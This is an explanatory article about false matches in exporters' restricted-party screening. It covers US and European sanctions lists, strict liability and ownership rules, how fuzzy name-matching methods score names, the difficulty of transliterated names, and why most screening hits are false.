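# False matches in restricted-party screening by exporters

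## Whom exporters must screen for, and why

In restricted-party screening, exporters compare the parties to a transaction with government lists of people, firms and addresses that they may not supply freely. Governments restrict exports by recipient as well as by product and destination, so an exporter may be free to ship a computer to Istanbul but not to a particular company there. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most export controls, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions. Both publish lists, as does the State Department, which controls arms exports. Exporters check their customers against these lists with software that allows for differences in spelling, and most of the people and firms it flags are not on any list.

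### One sale and its parties

In a hypothetical but ordinary sale, a manufacturer in California sells a rack of AI servers to a distributor in Rotterdam that already has a buyer, a company that runs a data centre outside Warsaw. A freight forwarder collects the crates and books the flight, a customs broker clears them on arrival, and a bank handles the payment. The manufacturer screens the distributor, the forwarder and the data-centre company, and usually the broker, the airline and the bank as well. For each, it checks the firm's name and address and often the name of a contact person, so one order can involve eighteen items to screen.

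Exporters usually screen at four points. They check a customer when they open its account, and again when an order arrives, because the order may name an end user they haven't screened. They repeat the check just before shipment, since weeks may have passed and the forwarder is often chosen late. When an agency changes a list, they screen all their customers against the new version. Sanctions lists change often. According to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), a review by the think tank CNAS, OFAC added 1,764 people and firms to its main list in 2025, while BIS added 183 to its Entity List. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, found no additions to the Entity List after October 2025.

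Exporters need to screen more than the direct customer. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian company that sold about $400,000 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes to two Chinese firms on the Entity List between 2021 and 2024. Every sale went through a distributor. BIS counted 18 violations and settled for a suspended penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods.

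### The lists and what they trigger

A match means different things on different lists. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it can indicate a strict prohibition, a licence requirement or a "red flag", a sign of a possible violation that the exporter must look into before going ahead. The table gives the main US lists. The counts are for 30 November 2026 and come from *Data Sources* by Sanctions Checklist, a screening site that loads the agencies' own files.

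| List | Agency | Effect of a true match | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied Persons List | BIS | No dealings that would breach the party's denial order | 1,518 |
| Entity List | BIS | Licence needed for some or all items under US export rules | 3,336 |
| Unverified List | BIS | Red flag to resolve; no licence exceptions | 222 |
| Military End User List | BIS | Licence needed for a specified set of items | 70 |
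| AECA Debarred List | State | No part in exports of defence articles | 797 |
| Nonproliferation Sanctions | State | Depends on the statute behind the sanction | 104 |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | OFAC | US persons may not deal with the party | 19,629 |

An exporter whose customer matches an Entity List entry can still apply for a licence under that entry's terms, but is unlikely to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 16 new licences for Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, all for special situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

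The Unverified List holds end users whose bona fides BIS could not confirm, typically because it could not complete an on-site check. If the Warsaw company were on this list, the manufacturer could still ship, but only after resolving the red flag. It could not use a licence exception, and for goods that need no licence it would first have to get a written statement from the company.

OFAC's SDN List is the longest. US persons may not have any dealings with a listed party without authorisation, whether or not exports are involved, and they must hold and report any of its property in their possession. BIS adds its own licence requirement for SDNs in certain programmes, such as those on terrorism and weapons proliferation. A State Department debarment is much narrower because it concerns defence articles. If a freight forwarder handling a commercial server were debarred, the exporter would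 have reason to ask questions, but the debarment alone would not bar the sale.

European lists add to the screening work. The servers in the example arrive in the Netherlands and end up in Poland, so the distributor and the buyer must obey EU sanctions. A manufacturer with a London office also has to consider UK sanctions. Sanctions Checklist counted 6,303 entries on the EU's financial sanctions list and 6,458 on the UK's. These lists overlap heavily with each other and with OFAC's, sometimes with different spellings of the same name, so a single customer can trigger several hits for the same listed party.

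The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* merges the US lists kept by Commerce, State and the Treasury into one file, which is updated every morning at five. Exporters can search it by hand, download it or connect their own software to it, and the search accepts inexact spellings. However, the lists on the agencies' own sites and the notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, remain authoritative, and the International Trade Administration tells users to check them before acting on a match. The merged file can also be out of date if an agency hasn't supplied its latest changes.

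AI Analytics' *US Consolidated Screening List (trade.gov CSL)*, an undated copy of the file, holds 25,660 parties and 31,341 aliases, or about 57,000 names. Screening the six firms and six contacts in the server sale therefore means comparing some 684,000 pairs of names, before any European lists are added. At that scale, even a very small rate of accidental resemblance will produce hits. The totals vary between sources. OpenSanctions' *Consolidated Sanctions* counts 375 denied persons where Sanctions Checklist has 1,518, and 38,455 SDN records where it has 19,629, probably because the two services define a separate entry differently. A figure for the size of the list therefore means little without its counting rule.

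### Liability without fault

US rules forbid certain sales, but no general rule requires exporters to buy screening software. Exporters screen because they are liable for a forbidden sale even when they made it in good faith. Under this strict liability, BIS can generally impose a civil penalty without showing that the exporter knew who the customer was.

The maximum fines are large enough to influence how exporters behave. *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets the maximum at $374,474 per violation under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind BIS's controls. The maximum is $377,700 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most OFAC sanctions. These 2025 figures still apply. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*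 (2026) explains that a government shutdown left agencies without the October 2025 price index they use to calculate the yearly increase.

Both statutes allow a penalty of twice the transaction's value where that exceeds the fixed sum, as it usually does for expensive equipment. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for exports to an Entity List party. The company's annual report describes the fine as the statutory maximum. BIS can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting, according to a 2024 BIS rule reposted by Publicnow, and an export ban could harm an equipment maker more than a fine.

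An exporter's knowledge also matters for criminal liability, which requires wilfulness. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Some export prohibitions also apply only when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of such a use or user, and the government can infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to look. An exporter who ignores a hit may therefore be worse off than one whose software never produced it. This is one reason companies keep a record of how they cleared each hit.

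Enforcement has become harsher, with civil and criminal penalties rising from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to BIS's annual report. CSIS traced six of the first seven enforcement actions of 2026 to Entity List violations. Its *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that government training and outreach to exporters have slowed, and that pending legislation could raise fines further.

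A false match takes up a reviewer's time and may delay a delivery, but missing a listed customer can cost the exporter several times the value of the sale. An exporter who weighs these outcomes will set up the software to accept many false matches in order to avoid one shipment to a listed customer.

### What a name does not reveal

Even perfect name-matching software would miss some Entity List entries, because they consist only of an address. BIS uses these entries for premises shared by a succession of shell companies, where listing each company would achieve little because the next one would have a new name. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) includes address-only entries among the lessons for exporters from the $1 million settlement that Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, reached with BIS in February 2026. Screening addresses can also flag blameless tenants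 of a listed building, and BIS has separate advice on near-matching addresses.

Ownership is harder to check than an address. OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked parties together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long applied Entity List restrictions to a listed firm's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries. It adopted OFAC's approach in September 2025 with *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule.

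Suppose one Entity List firm holds 30% of the Rotterdam distributor and another holds 25%. Together they own 55%, so under that rule the distributor is restricted as if BIS had listed it. If the exporter knows that a listed firm owns part of the distributor but cannot find out how much, it must resolve that red flag, apply for a licence or find an exception. A significant minority stake is also a red flag. BIS stated that exporters would be liable for mistakes "on a strict liability basis", and it conceded that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer be exhaustive. CNAS cites an estimate by WireScreen, a corporate-data company, that the rule could raise the number of Chinese parties under Entity List restrictions from roughly 1,300 to more than 20,000.

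The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. The US government suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. Exporters must still trace owners because OFAC's 50% rule remains in effect.

Whether an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips can depend on where the companies using their computing power are headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo,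 including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access for years. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that view to a 2009 advisory opinion that cloud computing capacity fell outside the export rules.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. One H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold.

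The Californian manufacturer therefore has to ask who rents time on the machines in Warsaw, and who owns those tenants. A tenant with a Polish name and address may have a parent in Shenzhen, and both companies may be absent from every list. If the data centre takes on such customers above the threshold after delivery, its operator needs a licence. Data centres that already served them when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January, so details such as the threshold may change.

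### Hits and matches

Screening software scores how alike two entries are, and the exporter chooses a threshold. A *hit* is a score at or above that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 85 and a list contains an invented firm, Baltic Orion Electronics of St Petersburg. A Hamburg customer called Baltic Orion Elektronik scores 91, which is a hit.

A hit is a *true match* if the customer is the listed party. For example, the Hamburg address might belong to a sales office of the St Petersburg firm, with the same registration number on its invoices. It is a *false match* if the customer is someone else, such as a family business that has sold marine radios in Hamburg since 1974. A *missed match* is a listed party that screening did not flag. If the St Petersburg firm orders under a Russian trading name that scores only 62, no hit appears and no reviewer sees the order.

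These terms apply only to parties on a list. After a true match, the exporter may still be able to ship with a licence or after resolving a red flag. Conversely, an exporter can be forbidden to supply an unlisted subsidiary of a blocked company, even though the software was correct not to flag its name. Someone has to find such companies by other means, and a test of name-matching software does not measure whether anyone did.

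Tracking exported AI chips raises a similar problem. A chip that fails a location check may have been smuggled or may just have lost its network connection, and someone has to find out which.

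## How matching software scores a name

Most screening programs follow the same steps to score a customer's name against the lists, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They clean up the text, split it into words and pick out the list entries that might match. They then score each one against the customer and compare the result with the threshold. Programs differ mainly in how they calculate the score, so one program may catch a misspelling that another misses.

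Mellat Insurance Company, an Iranian insurer, is on the SDN List, as OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* shows. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, used its name in a test of matching methods at the US Federal Reserve Board. For each listed name, they had a language model write a plausible variant and a similar name belonging to someone else. Here the variant was "Mellat Ins. Co." and the different name was "Mellot Insurance Corp." A good method should score the variant higher, but several common methods score the different name higher. The scores below come from applying each method's definition to these names.

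### Cleaning the text and finding candidates

Capital letters and punctuation rarely distinguish one company from another, so software removes them first. Allen and Hatfield converted every name to lower case, deleted the punctuation and split the name into words. They then replaced 17 common abbreviations with full words, such as "ltd" with "limited" and "intl" with "international", and used a separate list of 37 for addresses. The replacements apply only to whole words, so "co" becomes "company" without affecting a name like "Costa".

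Even simple cleaning rules can cause errors. "St" can stand for "street" or "saint", so a rule that expands it may turn St Mary's Lane into Street Mary's Lane. If the software deletes full stops, "N.P.C." becomes "npc", but if it replaces them with spaces, the name becomes three one-letter words. Oracle's *Restricted Party Screening*, the manual for a trade-compliance system that exporters use, says that the system treats an accented letter as different from a plain one, so "Goteborg" will match "Göteborg" less well than an exporter might expect. Rules for company suffixes also miss misspellings, such as "Lymited" for "Limited".

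The software next narrows the list, because comparing every customer with every listed name can take too long. In Allen and Hatfield's speed test, the conventional methods made 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds. At that rate, the 684,000 comparisons in the server sale would take about 12 seconds. But an exporter that rescreens 50,000 customers against 57,000 listed names needs 2.85 billion comparisons, which would take about 14 hours.

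Larger systems therefore build an index, like the one at the back of a book, that records which list entries contain each word or pair of letters. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes a search that uses an index to collect a broad set of candidates and then scores only those. The search returns the five best results unless the user asks for more. If the index does not bring up a listed party, the software never scores that party, so lowering the threshold will not recover it.

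### Counting edits

The *Levenshtein distance*, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one piece of text into another. To get a percentage, software usually compares this number with the length of the longer text:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer text)

After cleaning, "mellat insurance company" has 24 characters, including spaces. Shortening it to "mellat ins co" takes 11 edits (deleting "urance" and "mpany"), so the similarity is 1 − 11/24, or 54%. Changing it to "mellot insurance corp" takes only five edits (two substitutions and deleting "any"), so the similarity is 1 − 5/24, or 79%. With a threshold of 75, the software would flag "mellot insurance corp", which is a different company, but miss the listed company when its name is abbreviated to "mellat ins co".

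Edit distance gives this result because an abbreviation removes many letters without changing the meaning, while changing one letter can produce a different name. Expanding the abbreviations fixes part of the problem, as the table shows.

| Treatment of the names | "Mellat Ins. Co." | "Mellot Insurance Corp." |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case, no punctuation | 54% | 79% |
| "co" and "corp" expanded | 75% | 71% |
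| "co", "corp" and "ins" expanded | 100% | 71% |
| Company suffixes deleted | 63% | 94% |
| Company suffixes deleted, "ins" expanded | 100% | 94% |

Allen and Hatfield's list of abbreviations includes "co" and "corp" but not "ins". Using it gives the second row, where the variant moves ahead by only four points. Adding "ins" to the list makes the variant identical to the listed name.

Some tools delete company suffixes instead of expanding them, on the grounds that "company" and "corporation" do little to identify a firm. This raises the score of the name with "Mellot" in place of "Mellat" to 94%, because the only remaining difference is one letter in sixteen. A list of abbreviations can't resolve that difference, and the spelling alone doesn't show whether "Mellot" is another firm or a typing error.

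Edit distance works well for typing errors and small spelling differences. It also matches unrelated names when a long shared word counts for more than a short distinctive one. Allen and Hatfield's test names include NPC International and NVC International, which differ by one character in 17 and so score 94%.

### Shared beginnings and similar sounds

*Jaro-Winkler* similarity gives extra credit to names that start the same way. Matthew Jaro published the original measure in 1989, in work on matching census records from Tampa, Florida, and William Winkler added the credit for shared beginnings a year later. The calculation has two steps:

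Jaro = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) ÷ 3

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × p × (1 − Jaro)

Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two texts, and *m* is the number of matching characters. Two characters match if they are identical and their positions differ by no more than half the length of the longer text, minus one. The value *t* is half the number of matching characters that are in a different order. The value *p* is the number of identical characters at the start of the two texts, up to four.

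"Mellat" and "Mellot" each have six letters, five of which match in the same order. Their Jaro score is (5/6 + 5/6 + 5/5) ÷ 3, or 0.889. The Jaro-Winkler method adds 0.1 × 4 × 0.111, or 0.044, because the first four letters are the same, which brings the score to about 93%. Edit distance gives the pair only 83%.

On the full names, before abbreviations are expanded, Jaro-Winkler gives about 89% to "Mellat Ins Co" and 90% to "Mellot Insurance Corp". It penalises missing letters less than edit distance does, which raises the true variant's score, but it still cannot distinguish the two names. It also raises the scores of unrelated names that start with the same letters. "Marwan" and "Martin" score 84%, compared with 67% by edit distance.

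*Soundex* compares names by how they sound in English rather than how they are spelled. It keeps the first letter and turns the following consonants into digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. For example, D and T are both 3, and M and N are both 5. Vowels get no digit, double letters count once, and the code stops after three digits. Muhammad and Mohamed both become M530, although their edit-distance similarity is 63%.

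A short code also matches names that have little in common. Mellat and Mellot both become M430, but so does Melody. Abdullah and Abdelhadi are different Arabic names with the same code, A134, because Soundex drops everything after the third coded consonant. But Soundex gives Osama and Usama different codes because it always keeps the first letter. A related method, Metaphone, uses longer codes and more rules of English pronunciation, such as treating PH as F.

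### Comparing names word by word

Companies and people often put the words of a name in a different order, which edit distance handles badly. "Baltic Orion" and "Orion Baltic" have an edit-distance similarity of zero. *Token sort* puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before counting the edits, so these two names score 100%. But it also gives 100% to two different people named James Martin and Martin James.

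*Token set* also allows for missing words. It builds three texts from the two names: the words they share, the shared words followed by the rest of one name, and the shared words followed by the rest of the other. It compares the three with one another and keeps the highest score. If one name contains every word of the other, the score is 100%. Mehmet Murat Huyut, a researcher at a Turkish bank, used token set in an experiment with made-up customers based on the UK and EU sanctions lists. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) reports that it found all 200 listed people whose names had a changed word order or a missing part.

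Because of the same tolerance, a customer called just "Orion" scores 100% against Baltic Orion Electronics and every other listed firm with "Orion" in its name. Neither token method changes the Mellat names' scores of 54% and 79%, because their words were already in the same order and the abbreviations still don't match.

Some words also identify a firm better than others. Thousands of firms have "trading" in their names, but very few have "Mellat". Software can account for this by weighting each word by log(N/n), where *N* is the number of names on the list and *n* is the number that contain the word. If 1,140 of 57,000 names contain "trading" and three contain "rungra", the weights are about 3.9 and 9.9, so a match on "rungra" counts two and a half times as much.

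Suppose the weights are 10 for "mellat", 5 for "insurance" and 2 for "company", and only identical words count. "Mellat Ins Co" shares 10 of the 17 points with the listed name and scores 59%. "Mellot Insurance Corp" shares only the 5 points for "insurance" and scores 29%. This ranks the two names correctly without a list of abbreviations, but a rule that counts only identical words would miss a mistyped "Mellat". If the software gives credit for near matches, "Mellot" gets most of the 10 points and moves ahead again.

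Weighting can also give a single word too much influence on the score. *FMScreen*, an open-source program by the developer Cat-sushi that screens names against US and Japanese export lists, combines edit distance with weights for rare words. In the program's own example, a search for "888" scores 0.80 against Korea Rungra 888 Trading Co., a North Korean firm on the Japanese list. The two names share only the number, which many Asian businesses use because they consider it lucky.

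### The official search tools

OFAC's free search tool combines several of these methods. According to OFAC's 2020 description, *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the tool first uses Jaro-Winkler to compare the whole name with each full name on the list. It then splits the name into parts, compares each part with the parts of listed names using Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, and calculates a combined score. The user sees the higher of the two scores.

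Salv, which sells screening software, illustrates a similar method by comparing "shehadeh rafiq deha" with "shehadeh rafik". The whole names score 0.93. Word by word, "shehadeh" scores 1.0 and "rafiq" scores 0.92 against "rafik", while "deha" has no counterpart.

If a tool takes the higher of two scores, each extra method can raise a name's score but never lower it, so the tool catches more true variants but also flags more unrelated names. The Mellat names show how little combining methods may help. If the software averages the Jaro-Winkler scores of the individual words, the true variant gets 88% and the different name gets 90%, almost the same as their whole-name scores.

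The 2020 description no longer covers everything the tool does. OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) explains that OFAC added a third algorithm in January 2021 to the two already in use. OFAC advised users who had tested the old version to test again, since results might differ. In June 2026 OpenSanctions released a close copy of the current tool, based on OFAC's published explanation and the tool's behaviour. OpenSanctions says the copy's scores are within 5% of the original's.

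OFAC's sanctions search tool tolerates different spellings only in the name field, according to *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021). Its minimum-score slider starts at 100, an exact match, so users have to lower it to see near matches. OFAC intends the tool for looking up individual names. Companies that screen automatically have to download the list and run their own software.

The Consolidated Screening List's own fuzzy search uses the *Damerau-Levenshtein* distance, which counts substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps of two neighbouring letters. Stuart Ridgway of the International Trade Administration illustrated these edits with the word "star". A substitution gives "stir", an insertion gives "stars", a deletion gives "tar" and a swap gives "tsar". Ordinary edit distance doesn't include swaps, so it would count the change from "star" to "tsar" as two edits.

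The search ignores common words, including "company", "corp", "inc", "llc" and "university". The International Trade Administration's *CSL Search* page explains that "Water Corporation" returns the same results as "Water". This reduces the listed insurer's name to "Mellat Insurance". "Mellot Insurance Corp." is one edit away from that, while "Mellat Ins. Co." is six edits away. Users who know only an abbreviated name get better results by typing the distinctive word alone.

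### Two systems for exporters

Oracle's system lets the exporter choose among seven matching methods, which the manual calls engines. The simplest report only a full match or none. The Substring engine, for example, gives a full score to "Jorge" against "Jorge Salina Aguilar", because one name contains the other. The default is the Dice engine, which compares pairs of neighbouring letters. "Zidan" contains the pairs ZI, ID, DA and AN, and "Zida" contains the first three. Oracle scores two words with this formula:

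score = 2 × shared pairs ÷ (shared pairs + pairs in the word that has more)

The software matches each word with the most similar word in the other name, then averages the scores, giving longer words more weight. Oracle's example compares "Zidan Emad Abdelhadie" with "Zida Abdelhadi". The score for two words is twice the number of adjacent letter pairs they share, divided by the total number of letter pairs in both. "Zidan" has four letter pairs and "Zida" has three, all of them shared, so the score is 6/7, or about 0.85 as Oracle rounds it. "Abdelhadie" and "Abdelhadi" score 0.94, and "Emad" has no good match.

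The score depends on which name the software starts from. The longer name has 19 letters, and those in "Emad" add nothing to the score, so it scores 0.71. The shorter name has 13 letters, all in words that closely match a word in the longer name, so it scores 0.91. With the threshold of 0.85 in Oracle's example, the two names are a hit only when the software starts from the shorter one. Exporters can choose either direction, or have the software calculate both and use the higher score.

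How the software adjusts a score for name length affects how it handles a missing middle name. If the customer gives a shorter name than the one on the list, software that divides by the length of the listed name may miss the match. Software that divides by the length of each name in turn and keeps the higher score catches more shortened names, but it also gives high scores to customers whose names consist of one or two common words.

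Thomson Reuters sells a screening system that checks addresses together with names. The company's *DPS Search Engine* lists 13 kinds of name variation that the system recognises, including nicknames, initials, titles, missing spaces and words with similar meanings. Most customers set the match threshold at 80%. When an exporter requires both the name and the full address to match, the system weights them equally by default.

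Suppose a customer's name scores 95 against a listed party and the address scores 50. If the system averages them, the result is 72.5, which is below the threshold, so there is no hit. If the exporter lets either score suffice, the system uses the 95 and reports a hit. Averaging removes many false matches with people who share a listed party's name but live elsewhere. It can also miss a listed party that has moved to a new office, because the new address lowers the average even when the name matches almost perfectly.

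If the exporter enters only part of an address, the score can depend on the name alone. In that case, entering a country limits the hits to list entries that have an address in that country or no address at all. Filling in one more field can therefore change which hits appear for the same customer and the same lists.

### Why an 80 in one tool is not an 80 in another

A score has meaning only in relation to the method that produced it. The table shows how five methods rate "Mellat" against "Mellot".

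| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Soundex | 100 |
| Jaro-Winkler | 93 |
| Edit distance | 83 |
| Oracle's Dice engine | 75 |
| Oracle's Inverted Index engine | 60 |

At a threshold of 80, three of the five methods report a hit. Both Oracle engines count the same three shared letter pairs and differ only in what they divide by. Tools described as using edit distance can also disagree for this reason. RapidFuzz, a free software library that Huyut used, counts a substitution as two edits and divides by the combined length of both texts. On that scale, "Mellot Insurance Corp" scores 84% against the listed insurer instead of 79%, and "Mellat Ins Co" scores 70% instead of 54%.

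These percentages measure how similar two names are, not how likely the customer is to be the listed party. An edit-distance score of 80% means that the number of edits is a fifth of the length of the longer name. It ignores how many other people have that name. A few products try to estimate a probability. ComplyAdvantage's *How the Search Algorithm Works* defines its score as the predicted probability that a compliance analyst would escalate the result as a true match. Rare names count for more, so an exact match on a common name can score below a near match on an unusual one.

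Default thresholds vary with the scoring method. LexisNexis' *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search* has a default of 84%. OpenSanctions uses 0.7 for its main algorithm but suggests 0.5 for one of its older ones, which gives lower scores to the same pairs of names. An exporter who changes software suppliers but keeps the old threshold may get far more or far fewer hits. The same can happen after an update. OpenSanctions lets users choose the best current algorithm, whose scores may shift over time, or a fixed version.

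### Names from other scripts

Many listed parties write their names in Arabic, Chinese or Cyrillic script, so software has to work with spellings converted into Latin letters. Allen and Hatfield note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on OFAC's lists, and that text cleaning is less reliable for names in these languages. Their test names came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, so their results may not apply to the names that exporters find hardest to screen.

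Arabic writing usually leaves out short vowels. The name محمد consists of the four consonants M-H-M-D, and whoever writes it in Latin letters has to supply the vowels, so Muhammad, Mohammed and Mohamed can all be the same name. The spelling often depends on the language of the country where someone gets a passport. Huyut tested names as Turkish customers would write them, such as Abdurrahman for the listed spelling Abd al-Rahman. With the hyphen replaced by a space, that pair scores 75 on RapidFuzz's scale, well below the experiment's threshold of 85.

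Token-set matching found all of the listed people with exact names and 99% of those with typing errors, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names Huyut had respelled in Turkish. The customers were synthetic and rules generated the spellings, so the share found in a real customer file could be higher or lower. But the gap shows that a method can handle random mistakes very well and still miss many names whose spelling is correct in another country.

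Russian names keep their vowels, but there are several systems for converting Cyrillic letters, so Юрий can become Yuri, Yury, Iurii or Jurij. In Huyut's experiment, token set matching found 90.5% of the names converted from Cyrillic in the Turkish way.

Russian company names are also hard to match because a clerk may translate part of a name and transliterate the rest. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* gives the example of a firm that the US lists as "Limited Liability Company Promlogistika". Russian companies of this type usually put the abbreviation OOO before their names. "OOO Promlogistika" scores only 38% against the listed version by edit distance, although the distinctive word is identical. A cleaning rule that treats OOO and "limited liability company" as equivalent makes the two names match exactly.

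Software can avoid some of these problems by comparing names in their original script. Of the 7,103 entries in Huyut's test, 5,090 included a name in a non-Latin script. Huyut added a second search based on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with related meanings or spellings get similar numbers. The second search raised the share found to 96% for the Cyrillic names and 74% for the Arabic ones. FMScreen converts traditional and simplified Chinese characters to a common form before comparing them. Thomson Reuters' system matches Chinese, Japanese and Korean names with one another, but Russian and Arabic names only to English.

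Chinese causes the opposite problem to Arabic, since different names often end up with the same spelling. Pinyin, the standard way to write Mandarin in Latin letters, records the sound of each character. Many characters share a sound, and business documents nearly always omit tone marks. Companies named 华新 ("China new"), 华信 ("China trust") and 华芯 ("China chip") would all appear as Huaxin. If one of them is on the Entity List, the other two score 100% on every method described here, so no threshold can separate them. The exporter needs the Chinese characters, an address or a registration number to tell which company placed the order.

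## How many hits are false, and why

Screening produces false matches, like those between the companies called Huaxin, far more often than true ones. Published estimates of the share of matches that are false run from about 90% to 99%, but most come from companies that sell screening software, and exporters publish almost nothing. Such shares are plausible because only a tiny fraction of the parties an exporter screens are on any list.

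### The false-match share and the false-alarm rate

People use "false positive rate" for two different percentages. The *false-match share* is the fraction of hits that are false matches. The *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of unlisted parties that produce a hit. The false-match share can be 99% while the false-alarm rate is 1%, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a quoted rate.

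Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exporter screens 100,000 parties and five of them are on a list. The software's recall is 95%, so on average it flags 4.75 of the five. It also flags 2% of the other 99,995, or about 2,000. The false-match share follows from these counts:

false-match share = false hits ÷ (false hits + true matches)

The share of hits that are false is therefore 2,000 ÷ 2,004.75, or 99.8%. The software flags only 2 of every 100 unlisted parties, yet only about one hit in 420 is a true match. The table shows how the results for the same invented exporter change as the false-alarm rate falls.

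| False-alarm rate | False hits | True matches (average) | False-match share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 4.75 | 99.8% |
| 0.2% | 200 | 4.75 | 97.7% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 4.75 | 80.8% |
| 0.005% | 5 | 4.75 | 51.3% |

Cutting the false-match rate from 2% to 0.2% gives reviewers 1,800 fewer hits to check, but about 98% of the remaining hits are still false. For half of the hits to be true, the software would have to flag only about one in 21,000 unlisted parties.

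The share of hits that are false also depends on who the customers are. If 500 of the 100,000 parties were listed instead of five, the same software would find 475 of them and raise 1,990 false hits, so 81% of its hits would be false. An exporter with many customers in a heavily sanctioned industry could therefore report a much lower share than a competitor with identical software.

Huyut's experiment with synthetic bank customers is an extreme case of this. About one customer in ten was a listed person, and the rest included namesakes and people with similar names. Token set matching flagged 1,117 of the 1,200 listed people and 1,653 unlisted ones. Counting each customer once, it flagged about 15% of the unlisted customers, and only 60% of the customers it flagged were false matches. If it flagged listed and unlisted people at the same rates but only five customers in 100,000 were listed,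 99.97% of the flagged customers would be false matches. Huyut warns that the experiment's alert rates are not representative of a bank's.

It also matters whether a figure counts hits or customers. Huyut's software raised 5,823 hits, about two for every customer it flagged, partly because the UK and EU lists overlap. The 7,103 entries in the test covered only 5,296 people. A system that groups each customer's hits into one case would report about half as many matches as one that counts every hit, even if the matching were identical.

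### How list length raises the false-alarm rate

A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds like the work of careless software, but a very precise method can reach it when the list is long. The software compares each customer with every name on the list, and each comparison is another chance of an accidental resemblance. If *q* is the chance that one comparison produces a false hit and *N* is the number of listed names, then:

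false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose *q* is one in a million, again an invented figure. The software would then flag about 3% of unlisted parties when screening against a list of 30,000 names and aliases, and about 5.5% when screening against the 57,000 or so names in the Consolidated Screening List. At the higher rate, about half of all orders with 12 names to screen, like the server sale to Warsaw, would produce at least one false hit.

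New sanctions therefore create false matches even when the exporter and its customers have not changed. OFAC made 1,764 additions in 2025. If each has about two names, as the average party on the Consolidated Screening List does, they would cause about 350 to 400 extra false hits for every 100,000 customers, at the same one-in-a-million chance.

Some of these comparisons serve no purpose. Paul Constanzo, a director at the software company Descartes, points out that some organisations screen against every list they can get. He asks why a firm with no government contracts would check the US list of parties excluded from them. Even a true match on that list would be a nuisance, since it would not affect the sale.

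The formula unrealistically gives every comparison the same chance of a false match. A customer may resemble twenty people on the list if their name is common and nobody if it is rare. The average can still be 3%, but the same customers with common names will produce most of the hits.

### What exporters and universities publish

Calculating both rates requires knowing how many parties an exporter screened, how many hits the software raised and how many of those were true matches. No exporter, freight carrier or university appears to publish all three figures.

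The best official count from export screening comes from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses arms exports. It compares the parties on licence applications with its own watch list and uses the results to choose candidates for Blue Lantern, its programme of checks on foreign buyers. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the figures for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Two earlier summaries by the firm, *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems* and *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady*, cover 2021 and 2022.

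| Fiscal year | Entities on the watch list | Name matches reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over 224,500 | 72,472 |
| 2022 | over 229,000 | 65,677 |
| 2024 | about 241,000 | 102,907 |
| 2025 | about 295,000 | 173,514 |

Between 2021 and 2025, the list grew by about a third, while the number of name matches more than doubled. In 2022, the list grew slightly but the number of matches fell. List length therefore isn't the only cause, and the number of applications or the matching settings may have changed too.

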